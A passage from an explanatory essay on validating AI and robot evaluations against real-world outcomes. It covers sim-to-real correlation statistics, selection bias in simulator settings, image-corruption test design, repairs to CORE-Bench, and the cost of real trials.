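where V is the variance of the systems' true success rates and E is the variance that comes from having too few real runs. In the robot-arm study, each real success rate came from about 45 runs, so its standard error is about 7.5 points near 50%. Suppose a simulator predicts real success perfectly. If the systems' true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the measured correlation will be about 0.89. If the standard deviation is 3 points, it will be about 0.37, and most people would throw the simulator away. Getting back to 0.89 would take about 1,100 real runs per system.

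Running the simulator more often doesn't solve this. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports that correlation estimates stabilized as the researchers added simulated runs, up to 200 random starting positions. But extra runs only reduce noise in the simulated scores.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), the paper that introduced SIMPLER, criticises both Pearson and rank correlation for this sensitivity to small real differences. It proposes the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which penalises a simulator only slightly for swapping two nearly equal systems. But MMRV can never exceed the largest real gap between any two systems, so if five models all lie within 3 points of each other, a simulator that ranked them at random would score 0.03 or better. REALM's average was 0.030, the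 best of the three simulators in the robot-arm study before any extra training. An evaluator should report both correlation and MMRV, along with the real gaps between the systems.

Choosing systems of very different quality would almost guarantee a high correlation. But as with the image corruptions, that correlation wouldn't show whether the test can rank the leading systems.

### Choosing settings after seeing the answers

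Kadian and colleagues tested the same nine agents in 22 simulator settings and calculated a correlation for each. The 0.844 is the highest of these, so it is probably high partly by chance.

If none of the 22 settings had any predictive value and their scores were unrelated to each other, each correlation on Fisher's scale would be a random draw around zero with a standard deviation of 0.408. The largest of 22 draws is typically about 1.9 standard deviations above zero, or 0.78, which converts back to a correlation of about 0.65. But neighbouring settings differed only slightly in movement noise, so they gave fewer than 22 independent chances of a high correlation. If they were equivalent to four independent settings, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.4.

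The search may have inflated the 0.844 figure less than that suggests. The winning setting had wall sliding off and no movement noise. The original competition setting also had no movement noise, so fixing only the sliding bug would have given 0.844 without a search. But the interval of 0.41 to 0.97 assumes that nobody chose the setting by its result, so it is too optimistic if the search raised the figure at all.

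The researchers could have checked this without any new robot runs. They could have chosen the best setting using only the six agents with two of the sensor types, tested how well it predicted the results of the other three, and then rotated the groups. Leaving out a whole sensor group is a stricter test than leaving out one agent, because agents with the same sensor tend to fail in similar ways.

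The evaluator also chooses how to summarise the scores. Agnihotri and colleagues found that a segmentation model's worst score across the 15 synthetic corruptions tracked its performance in real bad weather slightly better than its average score did. That may be true in general or only of their models. Trying both summaries and reporting the one that better tracks real performance is the same kind of choice as doing so with two noise levels.

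New scenes can change the result as much as new systems. *PolaRiS* (2025), which rebuilds real scenes in simulation, reports a strong correlation with real results in six environments, with 20 real runs per controller in each. *SimFoundry* (2026), which presents a rival tool, reports a much weaker correlation for PolaRiS on SimFoundry's own tasks. SimFoundry's average correlation with real success was 0.911, and PolaRiS's was more than 0.59 lower, or at most about 0.32.

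These researchers were testing a competitor, PolaRiS, and didn't briefly train the controllers on its simulated data, a step that improves its correlation. Their retest therefore doesn't show that the original result was wrong, but it does show that someone who skips any part of the validated procedure, including extra training, can't rely on the published figure. SimFoundry's own average also needs a retest, because three of its seven tasks compared only three controllers.

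### Selecting corruptions that predict natural ones

Evaluators can also use validation to design a better hardened test. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for rules for choosing which synthetic corruptions to include in an image test. They started with 40 candidates, including blurs, noises, rotations and colour changes.

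The researchers first measured how much each pair of corruptions overlaps, which is how well training on one protects a classifier against the other. Suppose an ordinary classifier keeps 40% of its accuracy on blurred pictures. Training on blur raises that to 80% and training on noise raises it to 60%, so noise training gives half as much protection against blur as blur training does. If blur training gives 30% as much protection against noise as noise training does, the overlap score is the average of 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.4.

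Each corruption then had a list of 40 overlap scores, and an algorithm grouped the corruptions with similar lists into six categories. Five roughly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture. To check the categories, Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 classifiers lost under each corruption. Losses under two corruptions from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for two from different categories.

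They then built thousands of small tests by drawing corruptions at random from the categories. For each test, they correlated the classifiers' losses with their losses on five sets of natural or hand-made pictures. Three criteria improved the average correlation:

- **More categories.** With six corruptions in total, the correlation was 0.668 when they came from two categories, 0.694 from three and 0.716 from all six.
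- **Balance between categories.** In tests with 12 corruptions, it fell from 0.740 when every category had two to 0.680 in the most lopsided tests.
- **More corruptions.** With all six categories equally represented, it rose from 0.716 with six corruptions to 0.740 with 12 and 0.748 with 18.

The table compares the 18-corruption tests with ImageNet-C.

| Pictures | ImageNet-C | New selections |
|---|---|---|
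| ImageNet-A (filtered photographs) | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic versions) | 0.565 | 0.707 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.641 | 0.725 |
| ObjectNet (odd angles and backgrounds) | 0.807 | 0.796 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 0.857 | 0.785 |
| Average | 0.702 | 0.748 |

The average gain is modest, and it comes from the artistic pictures, the drawings and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-C is a better predictor for new, ordinary photographs, and ImageNet-P is better still, at 0.920. ImageNet-P is an older test that counts how often a classifier changes its answer as a picture changes slightly. A company that sorts customers' photographs should probably stay with the older tests, and one that sorts artwork should switch. This is a good reason to choose the outcome before the test. ImageNet-A is an odd choice of natural outcome, because its creators filtered it against ResNet-50 and eight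 of the 21 classifiers are versions of ResNet-50.

Differences in the classifiers' general quality probably raise all of these figures. Laugros and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy without adjusting for accuracy on clean pictures, which they say was similar enough across their classifiers to make this fair. Taori and colleagues did adjust for it, and found a correlation of only 0.24 between corruptions and ImageNetV2, compared with 0.857 in the Laugros study. The two studies also used different classifiers, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

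Because the overlap scores come entirely from synthetic pictures, nobody picked an individual corruption for matching a natural set, which is a clear advantage over a search through settings. However, Laugros and colleagues identified the three criteria with the same 21 classifiers and five sets of pictures that they used to report the gain, so the criteria still need testing on new classifiers and pictures.

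### Repairing a saturated test instead

Nadgir and colleagues repaired CORE-Bench Hard, the most difficult version of the code-rerunning benchmark, instead of hardening it.

The test had saturated quickly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 26.7%, but the same model scored 84.6% on the repaired version. The tasks had changed somewhat, but so had the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and keeps track of its work.

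Nadgir and colleagues looked for faults by having language models flag suspicious steps in the agents' logs, then checking those steps by hand. Of the 45 original tasks, 15 contained errors, such as a wrong answer key, and 20 allowed a shortcut. Four had both. In one task, the agent had to name the blue line in a plot, and it could guess the answer from the plotting software's default order of colours. They removed 16 tasks, corrected 15 and added 10, resulting in the 39 tasks of CORE-Bench v1.1. Accuracy was still saturated, with the best agent scoring 100% and the next four scoring 97.4%, one task fewer.

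They also built a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, to test whether the high scores would carry over to other fields. The scores stayed high, with 12 agents getting between 84% and 100%. Across those agents, the rank correlation between the two sets is only about 0.07, as one would expect from nearly equal systems. Eight of the 12 ran the same model with different settings, and one task on the smaller set is worth five points.

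Other measurements separated agents that accuracy couldn't:

- **Efficiency.** GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.
- **Reliability.** In repeated runs, five agents succeeded 93% of the time on average but put their confidence at only 32.1%. Their confidence was also no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.
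- **Scaffold.** GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. GPT-5.1's accuracy differed by about 40% between two versions of Codex CLI.

If a software update can change a score as much as it did in the last result, a comparison with real outcomes applies only to the model and scaffold version tested, and an evaluator should repeat it after a major update.

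Nadgir and colleagues tested whether an agent helps people reproduce results from papers. Five researchers worked on 20 papers in 50 sessions, 25 with GPT-5.4 and 25 without AI. The sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with it. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the others did. In 19 of the sessions with GPT-5.4, the agent did all the work after a person started it.

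Time saved on real papers is much closer to a real outcome than any score on a hardened test. But the five participants were study authors who knew when they had help, and the study measured speed but not whether the final answers were correct. It also included only one agent, so it can't show whether the agents that score highest on CORE-Bench also help most. Testing that would require the same experiment with several agents.

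### When real outcomes are worth the cost

A person had to watch Kadian and colleagues' robot for all 40 hours of real runs, while the simulated versions took less than a minute. The work grows quickly in larger studies. If the robot-arm study had used 100 real runs for each combination of its five models, nine tasks and four kinds of change, it would have needed 18,000 runs, about 16 times as many as it used.

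An evaluator can get by with fewer real runs by combining them with simulated ones. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run a controller in many simulated scenes, repeat a random few of those scenes on the robot, and use the difference to correct the simulated average. Suppose the controller succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes, and that in the 50 scenes repeated on the robot, it succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 60% in reality. Subtracting that 18-point gap from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

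The correction works even with a poor simulator, but it reduces the number of real runs needed only if the simulator is realistic enough. Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer real runs in their experiments, and they also describe a case in which the simulator was too unrealistic to reduce the number at all. As a rough estimate, with unlimited simulated runs and outcomes that vary equally in both settings, the method cuts real runs by a fraction 2r − 1, where r is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes in the same scene. So r must be above 0.5 for any reduction, and 0.6 for a 20% reduction. A correlation this high is harder to achieve than a correct ranking of systems, because the simulator has to predict which scenes a controller will fail in.

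For a single decision, validating a test may be more work than measuring the outcome directly. If two warehouse controllers fail 4.2% and 7.2% of the time in use, about 930 real tasks each would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% level. A warehouse that handles 10,000 tasks a day could split its work between them and have an answer by midday, as long as failures do little harm and someone is monitoring the controllers. A validated test is much more useful to a developer who compares hundreds of versions a year and can't run that many real tasks for each one. SIMPLER is intended for this use and does not aim to replace real tests completely.

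Hardened tests that nobody has validated are still useful for finding bugs. If a robot asked for tomato sauce fetches alphabet soup, the developer has found a fault, whether or not the test's rankings predict real-world performance. An agent that slides through a simulated corner also reveals a fault, though the first one to fix is in the simulator. Such tests can also catch regressions. If a new version of a controller fails under sensor noise that the old version handled, the developer should investigate before release, even if the noise isn't very realistic.

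Validation is necessary when someone wants to use the score to choose between two suppliers, estimate a failure rate or decide that a system is safe enough to release. It also matters when a developer wants to claim that a bug is fixed. A controller that now passes the noise test may have learned to handle only that kind of noise, and the developer has to try it with a real faulty sensor to find out.
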